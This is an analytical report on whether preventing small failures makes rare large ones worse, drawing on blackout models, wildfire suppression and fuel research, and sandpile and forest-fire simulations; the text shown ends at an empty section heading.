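# Does stability breed instability? Wildfire suppression, levees, finance, industrial safety and AI-run systems

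## What it means to say that stability breeds instability

"Stability breeds instability" is the claim that preventing small, frequent failures in a system makes its rare, large failures worse. Among network researchers, the best-known case is the power grid. Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a transmission grid that engineers keep upgrading in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*. In some models of this kind, measures that prevent small blackouts make large ones more likely.

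The idea is older than the grid models. The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) thought it at least conceivable that a responsible effort to get a steady catch from a fishery, or a steady flow from a watershed, might raise the chance of extinctions. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, the economist Hyman Minsky (1992) argued that long prosperity moves an economy from financing that keeps it stable to financing that makes it unstable. The Economist's *Minsky's moment* shortened this to "Economic stability breeds instability". *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and Holling's conception of Resilience and Stability* (2009), a post on the blog Macroeconomic Resilience, compared the two thinkers, and a reply on another blog argued for deliberately setting "financial forest fires". Network researchers have used the forest fire comparison too. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent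 networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) pairs extinguishing small forest fires with suppressing small blackouts, as if the two worked alike.

Stability may not lead to instability through the same process in every field. A forest accumulates fuel between fires whether or not anyone notices the lull, while a bank lends more because its managers see few past losses and conclude that the risk is low. We can therefore learn little about banks from evidence about forests until someone shows that the same process is at work in both. The same caution applies to AI systems that fix small faults in the operations they run before any person sees them.

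### Event sizes and heavy tails

In this report, a small failure is a frequent event that does limited, recoverable damage, and a large failure is a rare event that damages much of the system at once. Suppression is any measure that prevents, stops or absorbs small failures. An event-size distribution gives the number of recorded failures in each size range, and its tail is the part covering the largest events.

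For many quantities, extreme values hardly matter. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the example of height. The average American man is about 180 cm tall, and even the rarest exceptions differ from that by no more than a factor of about two. City populations, however, have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are common enough to matter. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but that figure is nearly useless because a large share of the population lives in cities hundreds or thousands of times bigger.

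Blackout sizes look more like the populations of cities than like people's heights. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, grouped six years of line outages at one utility in the northeastern United States into events. They found 558 events with ten or more outages, the largest with 1,540. The sizes roughly follow a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by the same amount. By their estimate, a tenfold increase in size makes events at least that large about twenty times rarer. Of the events with ten or more outages, roughly one in 20 should reach 100 outages and one in 400 should reach 1,000.

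A few events then cause much of the total damage, which makes the total hard to estimate. Ahmad and Dobson calculated that an index adding up raw outage counts would need 1,090 large events, or almost twelve years of this utility's data, to bring its standard error down to 10% of its mean. Their own index takes the logarithm of each count first and needs only 199 events, or a little over two years of data. But the logarithm shrinks the biggest events, which have to be counted at full size to tell whether suppression has raised total damage. This utility also had 93 events a year above the threshold, far more than most financial systems or river basins have.

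Researchers also dispute the exact shape of these tails. Clauset and colleagues tested twenty-four data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws and ruled the power law out for some of them. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) lists the slopes that different analyses have fitted to the same phenomena, over different ranges of size. For blackouts, measured by customers affected, the slopes run from 1.35 to 2.30. At 2.30, a tenfold increase in size makes events at least that large twenty times rarer, while at 1.35 it makes them only a little more than twice as rare. There is still reason to take large failures seriously, since a tail can be heavy without being an exact power law, but the disagreement probably makes forecasts of the largest future failure unreliable.

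A heavy tail is also not evidence that suppression produced it. One popular explanation for heavy tails in blackouts is self-organized criticality, the tendency of some slowly loaded systems to settle, without tuning, into a state where events of every size occur. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an analysis of nineteen years of North American blackouts, questions whether that explanation fits power grids.

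The distribution describes the failures themselves. What goes on between them needs a few more terms:

- The stock is whatever builds up between failures and feeds the next one, such as fuel, load or debt.
- The margin is the distance between how a system is running and the point at which it fails. In the grid model of Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system*, one such margin is spare generating capacity as a share of demand, and the simulated utility adds capacity once this falls to 20%.
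- The exposure is the people and property that a large failure would hit if it came.

### The argument in four premises

To get from "suppression works" to "suppression does more harm than good" takes four premises.

1. Suppression removes small failures.
2. Something then builds up, or people respond to the calm, or they lose information that the small failures used to supply.
3. This makes large failures bigger or more frequent.
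4. The added harm exceeds the harm that suppression prevented.

People who use the slogan tend to argue for the middle two and take the last for granted.

The grid model illustrates the proposed mechanism. Demand grows by about 2% a year, which reduces spare capacity. After a blackout, engineers repair the lines that failed or overloaded and give them more capacity. A blackout is costly, but it prompts the reinforcement that keeps the grid away from its limits. When Carreras and colleagues added random bursts of demand to the model, blackouts became more frequent and the average stress on the lines fell. They suggest viewing blackouts as a way for the system to release stress. This makes the result about small blackouts much less surprising, because fewer small blackouts mean fewer upgrades while demand keeps growing. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that engineers wait for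 lines to fail or overload before upgrading them. If a utility reinforced its lines based on forecasts instead, fewer blackouts would no longer mean fewer upgrades.

Carreras and colleagues describe a cleaner example, in which fridges, heaters and similar devices postpone their tasks whenever the grid's frequency strays outside a set range. This made small and medium fluctuations rarer. But the postponed tasks piled up, and occasionally many of them resumed together, so large fluctuations became more likely, with peaks in demand that could trigger a blackout. The stock here is easy to identify as the backlog of postponed tasks.

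In a later version, the devices in a group communicated and took opposite actions, one switching off as another switched on. The backlog shrank, and large fluctuations almost disappeared. Suppression had caused large failures by storing up disturbances, which the later design cancelled out instead.

Carreras and colleagues then tried demand control in the full blackout model, on an artificial grid of 400 nodes. Devices held back bursts of demand while total consumption was high and released them, at random moments, once it had dropped. As long as the bursts were small, control kept blackouts about as rare as on a grid with no bursts at all, and the largest blackouts became no likelier. The devices were moving load from hours when the grid was near its limits to hours when it had room. So even within the family of models that made the idea famous, preventing small failures does not always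 enlarge the big ones, and it seems to matter a great deal how the prevention works. (Control had a limit. With larger bursts, blackouts rose above the baseline anyway, and many of them moved to the night and early morning.)

Whether one large failure is worse than many small ones depends on how damage grows with size. In some systems, doubling the size of an event more than doubles the damage. A blackout of a few streets is a nuisance, but one that covers a region can also shut down water pumps and hospitals, and there may be no neighbouring crews left to help. In other systems, ten small failures may do about as much damage as one failure ten times the size, and then it's far from obvious that replacing the ten with the one makes things worse.

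### Three readings of the slogan

Much of the disagreement about the slogan comes from people defending different claims with the same words. At least three are in circulation:

1. The average reading: the failures that remain are larger on average.
2. The tail reading: large failures become more frequent, or larger, in absolute terms.
3. The total reading: total expected loss rises.

If a system suffers 100 small failures in a decade, each causing 1 unit of damage, and one large failure causing 50, the total damage is 150 units. Suppression that removes 90 of the small failures might also affect the large ones.

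| Case | Small failures | Large failures | Total loss | Average loss per failure | Readings that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 100 | 1 | 150 | 1.5 | – |
| Suppression, large failures unchanged | 10 | 1 | 60 | 5.5 | average |
| Suppression, large failures double | 10 | 2 | 110 | 9.2 | average, tail |
| Suppression, large failures triple | 10 | 3 | 160 | 12.3 | average, tail, total |

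If the number of large failures stays the same, the average loss per failure still almost quadruples, but only because suppression has removed small failures from the average. No one is worse off. If large failures double, suppression has made disasters more common but has still cut the total loss by more than a quarter. It does more harm than good only in the last row.

The point where the balance tips is easy to work out. Let *S* be the loss from small failures without suppression, *r* the share of that loss which suppression removes, and *L* the expected loss from large failures. If suppression multiplies *L* by *k*, the total rises when

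(*k* − 1)*L* > *rS*, or equivalently *k* > 1 + *rS*/*L*.

In the example that gives 1 + 90/50, so large failures would have to become 2.8 times as costly overall before suppression stopped paying. But suppose the one large failure costs 500 instead of 50, as it might where the tail is heavy. The threshold drops to 1.18. An 18% rise in large failures would then wipe out everything suppression had gained, and an 18% change in something that happens about once a decade is close to impossible to detect. (All this leaves out what suppression itself costs, which lowers the threshold further.)

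Luck can also make the managers of a suppressed system look very good. If large failures occur independently at an average rate of one a decade, about 37% of decades will have none. At three times that rate, about 5% will still have none. In a decade with no large failures, the suppressed system's losses total 10, compared with an expected 150 without suppression.

Real cases fall in different rows of the table. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires with and without firefighting. Under the heaviest suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average, yet the total area burned was smaller than with no suppression. Part of that rise in severity is what they call suppression bias, in which the fires that get past the crews are worse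 on average because the crews have already put out the mild ones. This supports the average reading but is not, by itself, evidence for the other two. Similarly, in the demand-control simulation, the average blackout grew slightly because there were more mid-sized events, while the tail did not change.

Other models do support the tail reading. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, studied a sandpile model, a toy system in which overloaded points spill onto their neighbours. They found that avoiding cascades in this model makes the tail heavier, so very large cascades become more likely, but cannot change the average cascade size. The expected damage from cascades therefore rises only if damage grows more than proportionally with cascade size.

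Only the total reading would justify letting small failures happen. If it is true, the tail reading must be true too, because if small losses fall and the total still rises, large losses must have risen. But large losses can rise without the total rising. A statistic showing that fires, crashes or outages have become more severe on average is therefore weak evidence for changing policy, even though it's the statistic people most often have.

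### The mechanisms behind the slogan

At least six processes could make large failures worse once small ones stop, and they call for different remedies. For example, burning off undergrowth can reduce the fuel that has built up in a forest, but a bank that takes more risk because it expects a rescue needs a different remedy.

- Accumulation: the fuel, load or debt that a small failure would have used up stays in the system and feeds a later one.
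- Loss of variety: rules that hold a catch or a herd constant produce systems that, according to the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996), gradually lose resilience and then break down under disturbances they could once absorb, which is why Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural* Resource Management, advise managers to retain critical types and ranges of natural variation.
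- Growing exposure: people build on land that rarely floods any more, so the flood that finally overtops the levee reaches far more of them.
- Risk-taking: borrowers and lenders who have seen few defaults take on more debt, and a smaller loss is then enough to ruin them.
- Expected rescue: people take more risk because they expect a public body to bear part of the loss, an effect that economists call moral hazard.
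- Lost information: an organisation that sees few small failures learns less about where its weak points are, and its margin can shrink through many small, reasonable decisions before anyone notices.

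## Wildfire suppression and the build-up of fuel

Wildfire is the usual example of accumulation because the fuel is visible. Dead needles, fallen branches, brush and young trees build up on the forest floor, and when a crew puts a fire out, most of this fuel remains for the next one. This account fits some forests very well and others hardly at all. Fire crews also change which kinds of fire are left to burn, and a warming climate has made fires harder to stop, so much of the research involves separating these effects.

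### US fire policy from 1910 to 2026

In August 1910, fires burned about three million acres in Idaho, Montana and Washington, most of it in two days, and killed more than 80 people. The US Forest Service, then five years old, concluded that crews had to reach fires while they were small. In 1935 the agency began requiring crews to have every new fire under control by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported.

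For most of the 20th century, crews contained wildfires with an ease they no longer have, according to Williams, Hansen and colleagues in *The Western United States Large Forest-Fire Stochastic Simulator (WULFFSS) 1.0* (2025). In *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (2026), Bellisle and Brown report that Michael Dudley, a retired Forest Service fire director, blames the 10 a.m. rule for today's overgrown forests.

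The policy began to change in 1968, when the National Park Service accepted that some fires should burn. The Forest Service gave up the 10 a.m. rule in 1978. In a few large protected areas, managers let lightning fires burn under supervision. Elsewhere, crews lit fires on purpose to reduce fuel (prescribed burning).

In 2026 the federal government returned to a policy of suppressing every wildfire. In April, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told his department to start the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy applied to every wildfire" (Richards, 2026, *Burgum's wildfire mandate*). The order covers the new US Wildland Fire Service, which took over firefighting from four Interior agencies. The U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) sets the same strategy for every unplanned fire in the national forests, though prescribed burning continues there.

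Burgum argued that after a winter of little snow, a small fire could quickly become dangerous. Brian Fennessy, the head of the new service, was still defending the order in August, when he challenged critics to say where in the West they wanted fire on the ground, as Richards reports in *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn* (2026). This position is reasonable for a single dry season, but the critics are mostly worried about later seasons, when the fuel will still be there.

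The order probably changes the outcome of only a small share of fires, because the four agencies were already putting out 98% of those they handled. But the other 2% include the remote fires that managers might have left alone to clear fuel. In 2025 the national forests had their most wildfires since 2016, and the Forest Service held the area burned to nearly half the ten-year average. Supporters of full suppression would call that a success, but one season's results can't settle the argument, because people who worry about fuel would also expect suppression to reduce the area burned in the short run.

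### How fuel carries fire into the crowns

Fuel build-up matters most in the dry pine forests of the western United States, where fires came every 5 to 30 years before European settlement. A fire in such a forest burns mainly grass and fallen needles. The older pines survive because their bark is thick and their lowest branches are above the short flames. The fire kills most seedlings and saplings and burns some of the dead wood, leaving large, widely spaced trees over open ground. Grass soon grows back there and can carry another light fire. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 western forest fires, in which the loss of fuel in one fire tended to limit the spread of later fires for 5 to 20 years.

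Without fire, needles and branches pile up, and the next surface fire has more to burn. Saplings that a fire would have killed grow up under the old trees. Many of them are firs, which tolerate shade and keep their low branches, so flames can climb from the brush into the saplings and then into the crowns of the old pines. Foresters call these small trees ladder fuels. Where the crowns have grown close together, fire can pass from one to the next and kill trees that had survived many earlier fires.

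The Canadian fire researcher C. E. Van Wagner put numbers on the climb in *Conditions for the Start and Spread of Crown Fire* (1977). In his formula, a surface fire ignites the crowns above it once its intensity reaches

*I* = (0.01 × *h* × (460 + 25.9 × *m*))^1.5

where *I* is the heat released each second along a metre of the fire's front, in kilowatts, *h* is the height of the lowest branches in metres, and *m* is the water in the needles as a percentage of their dry weight. Take *m* as 100. If the lowest branches are 6 metres up, the fire needs an intensity of about 2,500 kilowatts per metre. If ladder fuels bring them down to 1 metre, it needs only about 170, or roughly a fifteenth as much.

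The intensity of a surface fire depends on how much fuel burns and how fast the fire moves, so burning twice as much fuel at the same speed doubles the intensity. Fuel build-up makes surface fires more intense and also makes the crowns easier to light, so it narrows the gap between a surface fire's intensity and the intensity needed to ignite the crowns.

Some of the fuel that people blame on suppression would have built up without any firefighting. Fires had already become much rarer in parts of the West by about 1880, a quarter of a century before the Forest Service existed, because cattle and sheep had eaten the grass that carried the flames, and settlers and governments had disrupted deliberate burning by Indigenous peoples.

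### The fire deficit

In *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, Parks, Guiterman and colleagues (2025) used scars in tree rings to estimate how much fire is missing. When a fire wounds a tree without killing it, the tree grows over the wound, and researchers can date the scar to the year. The team counted each of 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada as burned in a given year if at least two trees, and at least 10% of the trees there, had a scar from that year. They then compared the scar records from 1600 to 1880 with satellite-era maps of fires from 1984 to 2022.

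At the old rate, the sites would have burned 4,346 times in those 39 modern years. They burned 989 times, or 23% of that number. The most widespread modern fire year was 2020, when 6% of the sites burned. That was the average for a year before 1880, and in 1748 the figure was 29%. Some of these gaps reflect where researchers collected fire scars, but when the team weighted each part of the map equally, the figure was still 17% for 1748, against 5% for the worst modern years.

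So suppression has not made the tail of area burned heavier than it was before 1880, but it has probably made the tail of severity heavier. Parks and colleagues think that recent fires are likely unprecedented in the share of trees they kill and in their harm to people. The old fires can't have been very severe at the scarred sites, because every scarred tree survived the fire that scarred it. The claim that large fires have become worse therefore depends on whether "large" refers to hectares burned or trees killed, and much of the public argument switches between the two meanings.

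The deficit is also an indirect measure of fuel, because it measures missing fires, and the amount of fuel each one leaves behind depends on what grows there. In parts of the eastern United States, shade-tolerant trees have moved into oak and pine woods that no longer burn, and their damp shade and litter make the woods harder to ignite. Fire exclusion has made a spreading fire less likely in those places, although they can still burn in severe drought, as parts of the southern Appalachians did in 2016.

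*Nearly three-quarters of western US overdue for wildfires* (2025), a release from the American Geophysical Union, describes research that estimated that nearly 38 million hectares of the West are overdue for fire. Parks and colleagues give some evidence that managers can work through such a backlog. Parts of Yosemite National Park and the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico, where policy changed in the 1970s, have returned to roughly their old fire frequency, and the risk of severe fire there has fallen.

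### Forests where crown fire is natural

Scar records work best where trees survive fires. In much of the boreal forest, the belt of conifers across Canada and Alaska, fire naturally burns through the crowns and kills most of the trees, so scar records work less well there. The Taiga and Hudson Plain was the only region in the scar study with more fire than expected, at 159% of the old rate, but that figure comes from only 35 sites with a short early record.

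High mountain forests of spruce, fir and lodgepole pine also burn rarely and severely, often with a century or more between fires. The fuel argument is much weaker in these places. If large fires naturally come 200 years apart, 40 years of firefighting adds only a fifth to the usual interval, and the forest was going to burn through its crowns anyway. In a dry pine forest, the same 40 years could prevent several fires.

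The Yellowstone fires of 1988 are a poor example of suppression backfiring, though people often cite them as the classic one. They burned roughly 800,000 acres, or more than a third of the national park, during a severe summer drought with strong winds. The ecologists William Romme and Don Despain reconstructed the past of the forest, much of it lodgepole pine, in *Historical Perspective on the Yellowstone Fires of 1988* (1989) and found that fires on a comparable scale had burned there around 1700. Suppression had been effective in the park's back country for only a few decades. It may have delayed some burning, but it had done little to change a forest whose large fires come centuries apart.

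Allowing small failures, such as minor fires, reduces the build-up only if they consume a meaningful amount of it, and at Yellowstone they consumed little. From 1972 the park's managers let many lightning fires burn, but by the end of 1987 these had covered only roughly 34,000 acres, or about 4% of the area that burned in 1988. In most years the forest was too damp for them to spread far.

### The dispute over chaparral

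The role of fuel is most disputed in chaparral, the dense evergreen shrubland of southern California. The Mexican border seemed to offer a natural experiment, because the same kind of shrubland grows on both sides but only the Californian side had a long history of organised firefighting. In *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Northern Baja California* (1983), the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to map fires in both regions. Baja California had many small fires, while southern California had fewer and larger ones. Minnich concluded that suppression had reduced the number of fires but not the total area burned. He argued that in Baja California, the patches left by small fires kept later fires from spreading.

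The ecologists Jon Keeley and C. J. Fotheringham disputed this in *Historic Fire Regime in Southern California Shrublands* (2001). Their main objection was that the border separates more than two firefighting policies. The hot, dry Santa Ana winds that drive California's largest fires are weaker or less common over much of the Baja shrubland, and people there use the land differently and light fires at different times. Keeley and Fotheringham also pointed to very large fires in southern California before organised suppression, including one in 1889. (Minnich later argued that newspapers had greatly exaggerated that fire.)

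*Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes* (1999), co-written by Marco Morais, examined California's fire records back to 1910. The area burned had not declined over the century and the average fire had not grown, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression was replacing small fires with large ones. Large fires had also burned through young shrubs.

Keeley and Fotheringham seem to have the better case, mostly because of how young shrubs burn. The build-up argument requires that added fuel keep increasing the danger. If chaparral can carry a wind-driven fire within a decade or two of the last one, further years without fire add little to the danger, and a patchwork of recent burns won't reliably stop the most damaging fires. Minnich's patches could still slow fires in calmer weather.

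In southern California, the number of ignitions may matter more than the amount of fuel. Fires started by people account for 86% of the area burned there, according to *Large role of anthropogenic climate change in driving smoke concentrations* (Feng, Mickley and colleagues, 2025).

### Suppression bias

Suppression bias, the tendency of crews to put out mild fires more often than severe ones, can make the average fire worse even where fuel never builds up. Its effect is immediate, whereas fuel build-up acts indirectly and takes years.

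The two are very hard to separate using data from real fires, because people fight fires almost everywhere, which leaves nothing to compare with. Kreider and colleagues instead drew 1,000 ignitions, each with its own date, wind and moisture, and simulated each one under five levels of suppression. The weather, slope and fuel were the same each time, so any difference had to come from the firefighting. They repeated this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, and separately at each of 25 levels of fuel, for a total of five million simulated fires in each comparison.

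Simulated crews first tried to stop a fire early. Under maximum suppression, they reached it after one hour, and their chance of success fell as the fire got bigger and more intense. If the fire escaped, they could still prevent some of its growth, but almost none above a certain intensity. Kreider and colleagues also tried what they call progressive suppression, in which crews skip the early attack and then work harder against intense burning than against mild burning.

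| Result | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire burned at high severity | baseline | more than doubled | 15–17% lower |
| Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 3 | baseline | 0.21–0.22 higher | 0.03–0.04 lower |
| Time for yearly burned area to double as the air dries | 39 years | 14 years | 44 years |
| Time for yearly burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 years | 19 years | 133 years |

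The rise in average severity under maximum suppression was as large as the effect of either 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario or 102 years of fuel build-up. The largest 1% of fires also made up 91% of the area burned under maximum suppression, against 4% with no suppression. The real figure for the United States is 98%, which is close to the result under maximum suppression.

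Maximum suppression shortened the doubling time of the area burned, but it still lowered the total. The area grew faster in percentage terms because it started from so little. An increase from 1 hectare to 2 is a doubling, and so is an increase from 40 to 80. People used to very little fire would notice the change sooner, which is a problem for anyone planning towns or fire budgets, but they would not see more fire than they would have without crews.

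The simulation also could not have shown suppression making large fires larger. It modeled each fire as if no earlier fire had happened, so fuel that crews saved from one fire never fed another, and a suppressed fire could only be the same size as it would have been without suppression, or smaller. Kreider and colleagues reasonably say that this may understate the harm, since real suppression also leaves fuel behind. Evidence that suppression gives the distribution of fire sizes a heavier tail still has to come from other sources.

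The 4% figure also deserves some caution because fuel in the model was continuous. No simulated fire ran into a lake, a bare ridge or last year's burn, so unsuppressed fires could keep going as long as the weather allowed. This probably made them more alike in size than fires on a real landscape would be.

Unlike fuel build-up, suppression bias can't be cured by removing fuel, because it comes from choosing which fires to fight. Letting more mild fires burn would help, and Kreider and colleagues found that even moving from maximum to moderate suppression greatly reduced the bias. Progressive suppression, which concentrates on intense fires and lets mild ones burn, is harder to carry out because some fires are too intense for any crew to stop, and few managers would leave a mild fire alone when it is close to houses. The 2026 policy moves towards maximum suppression, and its defenders can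 fairly say that this will usually mean less burned land in a given season.

### Separating climate from fuel

Burned area in western US forests has risen about tenfold since 1985, and both fuel and climate could explain the rise. Feng and colleagues estimated the effect of climate from 1992 to 2020. They trained statistical models on how burned area in five regions had varied with weather and vegetation, then used climate models to remove the human contribution to the weather and ran the fire models again. Without climate change, the predicted burned area across the West was 35% of the area that actually burned.

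The share due to climate change ranged from 33% to 82% by region. It was especially high for lightning fires in the forested mountains, at 69% in the northwestern ranges and 92% in the southwestern ones, and low, at 35%, for fires that people started in southern California. (The models underestimated burned area in extreme years by 19%, so they are least reliable for the years that matter most.)

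Even if climate accounts for a large share of burned area, fuel may still be important, because the two shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose burned area is proportional to fuel times dryness, and that suppression has doubled the fuel while warming has tripled the dryness. Burned area is then six times what it was. Without the warming, it would be only twice the original, so climate accounts for 67% of the total. Without the extra fuel, it would be three times the original, so fuel accounts for 50%. The shares add up to 117% because each cause increases the effect of the other. Williams and colleagues describe an interaction of this kind in the dry forests, where fire exclusion is partly responsible for how strongly burned area responds to warming and drying.

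*Intensifying Fire Season Aridity Portends Ongoing Expansion of Severe Wildfire* (Parks, Coop and Davis, 2025) reports that the area burned severely in western forests grew 15-fold between 1985 and 2022, while the total area burned grew 10-fold. The increases were similar in forests that used to burn lightly every few decades and in forests that naturally burn severely at intervals of more than 200 years. Suppression can't have added much unnatural fuel to forests that naturally go so long between fires, so something else must have driven the increase there, probably drier fire seasons.

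The effect of fuel is clearer in California. In *High-severity fire now dominant in California forests*, Hung and Williams mapped the severity of 4,391 forest fires from 1985 to 2024. The area burned at high severity rose thirtyfold, and from 2012 high severity was the most common class. The shift was strongest in forests with the most plant material, which they take as a sign that fire exclusion has amplified the effect of drying.

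That is plausible, but a forest can be dense for other reasons. Some places are wetter, and timber companies plant trees close together. *Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire* (2025) cites an analysis of 154 California fires in which the odds of burning at high severity were 1.8 times higher in private industrial forests than on public land. A modelling study described in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Change and Fire Suppression* found that warming can also limit fuel build-up by slowing plant growth in arid places. The effects of warming varied even within a single watershed, so one figure for fuel's share across the whole West might not mean much.

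The most defensible view seems to be that drying accounts for much of the recent rise in burned area across the West, and that extra fuel makes fires in dry forests kill more trees. If so, thinning and controlled burning can reduce the damage in particular places. They can't stop the air from drying, as Hung points out in UCLA's *High-severity fires burn 30 times more acreage than 40 years ago*.

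Larger fires will also use up some of the fuel. Williams and colleagues describe simulations of parts of the Sierra Nevada in which this feedback lowered the projected increases by 10–15%. A much simpler simulation treated all the western forests as one unit and assumed a very strong feedback. Burned area then grew half as fast as with no feedback, but it still rose rapidly until the simulation ended in 2050.

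## Mathematical models in which preventing small events enlarges the large ones

Nobody can rerun a century of fire policy on a real forest with half the ignitions, but physicists have done this on simplified model forests. These models have no weather, slopes or crews and are far cruder than the simulator that Kreider and colleagues used. But they are simple enough that a few lines of algebra show why fewer events can mean larger ones, and which conditions the result depends on. People have long been tempted to apply the result directly to real forests. *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality* suggests, as a possible lesson of one such model, that putting out every real fire could make an uncontrollable one more likely.

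### The forest-fire model

Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published the standard version in 1992. The forest is a square grid, and each site on it either holds a tree or is empty. Two things happen at each step:

- Each empty site grows a tree with probability *p*.
- Lightning strikes each tree with a much smaller probability *f*. The tree burns, along with every tree connected to it through a chain of neighbours.

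Fires burn out before any new tree can grow. Between fires, new trees fill the gaps and connect separate clusters, so a later strike can burn more trees.

The average fire size follows from counting trees. Let *ρ* be the share of sites that hold a tree and *N* the number of sites. In one step, *p*(1 − *ρ*)*N* new trees grow on average, and lightning starts *fρN* fires. In the long run as many trees must burn as grow. If the average fire burns *s* trees, then

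*fρN* × *s* = *p*(1 − *ρ*)*N*, and so *s* = *p*(1 − *ρ*)/(*fρ*),

which is the balance equation that Schenk, Drossel and Schwabl, in *The self-organized critical forest-fire model on large scales*, start from.

Older simulations suggested that *ρ* is about 0.408 when lightning is rare. At that density, the average fire burns about 1,450 trees if growth is 1,000 times as likely as lightning (*p*/*f* = 1,000). Halving the frequency of lightning raises *p*/*f* to 2,000 and roughly doubles the average fire, because *ρ* hardly changes. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger measured densities of 0.3976 and 0.4006 at those two ratios, which give average fires of about 1,515 and 2,990 trees.

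So halving the ignitions reduces the number of trees that burn per step, *p*(1 − *ρ*)*N*, by only half a percent. The forest has about half as many fires, but the average fire is nearly twice as big. The largest fires grow slightly more, to about 2.1 times their former size on the scaling that Schenk and colleagues report. The average and tail readings of the slogan therefore hold here, and the total reading narrowly fails.

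This model reduces the number of ignitions but does not include firefighting, so every fire burns its whole cluster. The result would also apply to crews who put out a random half of all fires at the first tree, since the forest there would look as if lightning had never struck. We can infer much less from it about crews who limit fires that have already spread.

*Birth-death-suppression Markov process and wildfires* (Hulsey, Alderson and Carlson, 2023) models firefighting, which makes large fires rarer in the model. It treats a single fire as a population of burning parcels. Each parcel lights new ones at one rate and burns out at another, while crews put out parcels at a fixed rate however big the fire is. If the crews' rate is twice the rate at which one parcel burns out, crews account for two-thirds of the rate at which parcels go out when one is alight, and about 2% when 100 are.

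Firefighting of this kind works almost entirely on small fires, but it also makes large fires rarer because they start small. *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024) shows that when spread and burning out are nearly in balance, the chance that a fire reaches size *J* falls off as *J* to the power −(1/2 + *γ*/2). Here *γ* is the crews' rate divided by the rate at which one parcel burns out. Without crews, fires that reach size 10*J* are about a third as common as fires that reach size *J*. With *γ* = 1, they are a tenth as common.

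The two models differ in whether the stock regrows. In this one it doesn't, so, as in the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, stopping a fire today leaves no fuel for a later one.

### A sandpile with a controller

Noël and colleagues model a sandpile in which a controller can choose how often small events happen. The pile is a random network of a million nodes, each linked to three others. A node can hold two grains. A third makes it topple, which sends one grain to each neighbour, and the neighbours may topple in turn. Every grain that moves has a small chance *ε* of disappearing. The size of an event is the number of topplings in the cascade.

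Sand leaves the network only when grains disappear as they move. Each drop adds one grain, and each toppling moves three grains, losing 3*ε* of a grain on average. For the amount of sand to stay steady, each drop must cause an average of 1/(3*ε*) topplings, counting the drops that cause none. With *ε* = 0.05, that is about 6.7.

The controller sets *μ*, the probability that a dropped grain lands on a full node and starts a cascade. A low *μ* is like putting out every fire, and a high *μ* like lighting fires wherever the fuel is ready to burn. The controller can't change the network or *ε*, and so can't change the number of topplings, only whether they come in many cascades or a few. The cascades that occur have an average size of 1/(3*εμ*).

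| With *ε* = 0.05 | *μ* = 5% | *μ* = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Cascades per 1,000 drops | 50 | 990 |
| Average size of those cascades | 133 | 7 |
| Topplings per 1,000 drops | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| Chance that a full node's neighbour is also full | 52% | 42% |
| Further topplings that each toppling sets off | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The last two rows, which follow from their formulas, show why the tail gets heavier. To avoid a cascade, the controller has to drop the grain on a node that still has room, which uses up that room. When a cascade does start, it reaches more full nodes. If each toppling set off one more on average, the pile would be critical, with cascades of every size, and at *μ* = 5% it is almost there. The pile was not critical before the controller intervened, and her attempts to avoid cascades pushed it closer to that point.

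*Sand and fire* (Gang, Jia and Herniter, 2021) describes an earlier sandpile experiment by Ishii and colleagues with a similar result. When an agent placed each grain to cause the smallest possible avalanche, exceptionally large avalanches became much more likely.

### Why the cost of large events decides the argument

Because the number of topplings is fixed, avoiding cascades does as much damage as triggering them, unless damage grows more than proportionally with a cascade's size. If damage is proportional to size, avoidance is probably better, because 950 of its 1,000 drops pass without incident, and utilities and investors usually value quiet days.

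One cascade of 133 topplings replaces 19 cascades of 7. Suppose the cost is the size raised to the power 1.5. The single cascade then costs about 1,530 and the 19 small ones about 350 between them, so avoidance is more than four times as expensive. (This uses only the average sizes. The real gap would be wider, since a heavy tail contains cascades far above the average.)

Noël and colleagues looked for the value of *μ* that minimised expected cost for an idealised distribution of cascade sizes, again with *ε* = 0.05, counting each quiet drop as a benefit of 1. When cost rose as size to the power 1.3, the best *μ* was about 24%. When each toppling beyond the thousandth cost about 17 times as much as each earlier one, the best *μ* was about 38%. Raising the power from 1.3 towards 2 increased the best *μ*, because the largest cascades then dominated the expected cost.

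Both of the best policies still suppress cascades, though much less aggressively than the 5% policy does, so this is probably not an argument against suppression. Deepak Dhar and Satya Majumdar calculated in *Abelian sandpile model on the Bethe lattice* (1990) that seven in twelve nodes are full in a pile of this kind with almost no loss. Without intervention, somewhat more than half of all drops would therefore start a cascade, and under both of the best policies fewer do.

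We can't tell from a sandpile model whether real damage grows more than proportionally with the size of an event. It plausibly does for blackouts, but this is less clear for fires, because a huge fire in remote forest may do less harm than a small one at the edge of a town.

### Triggering avalanches early

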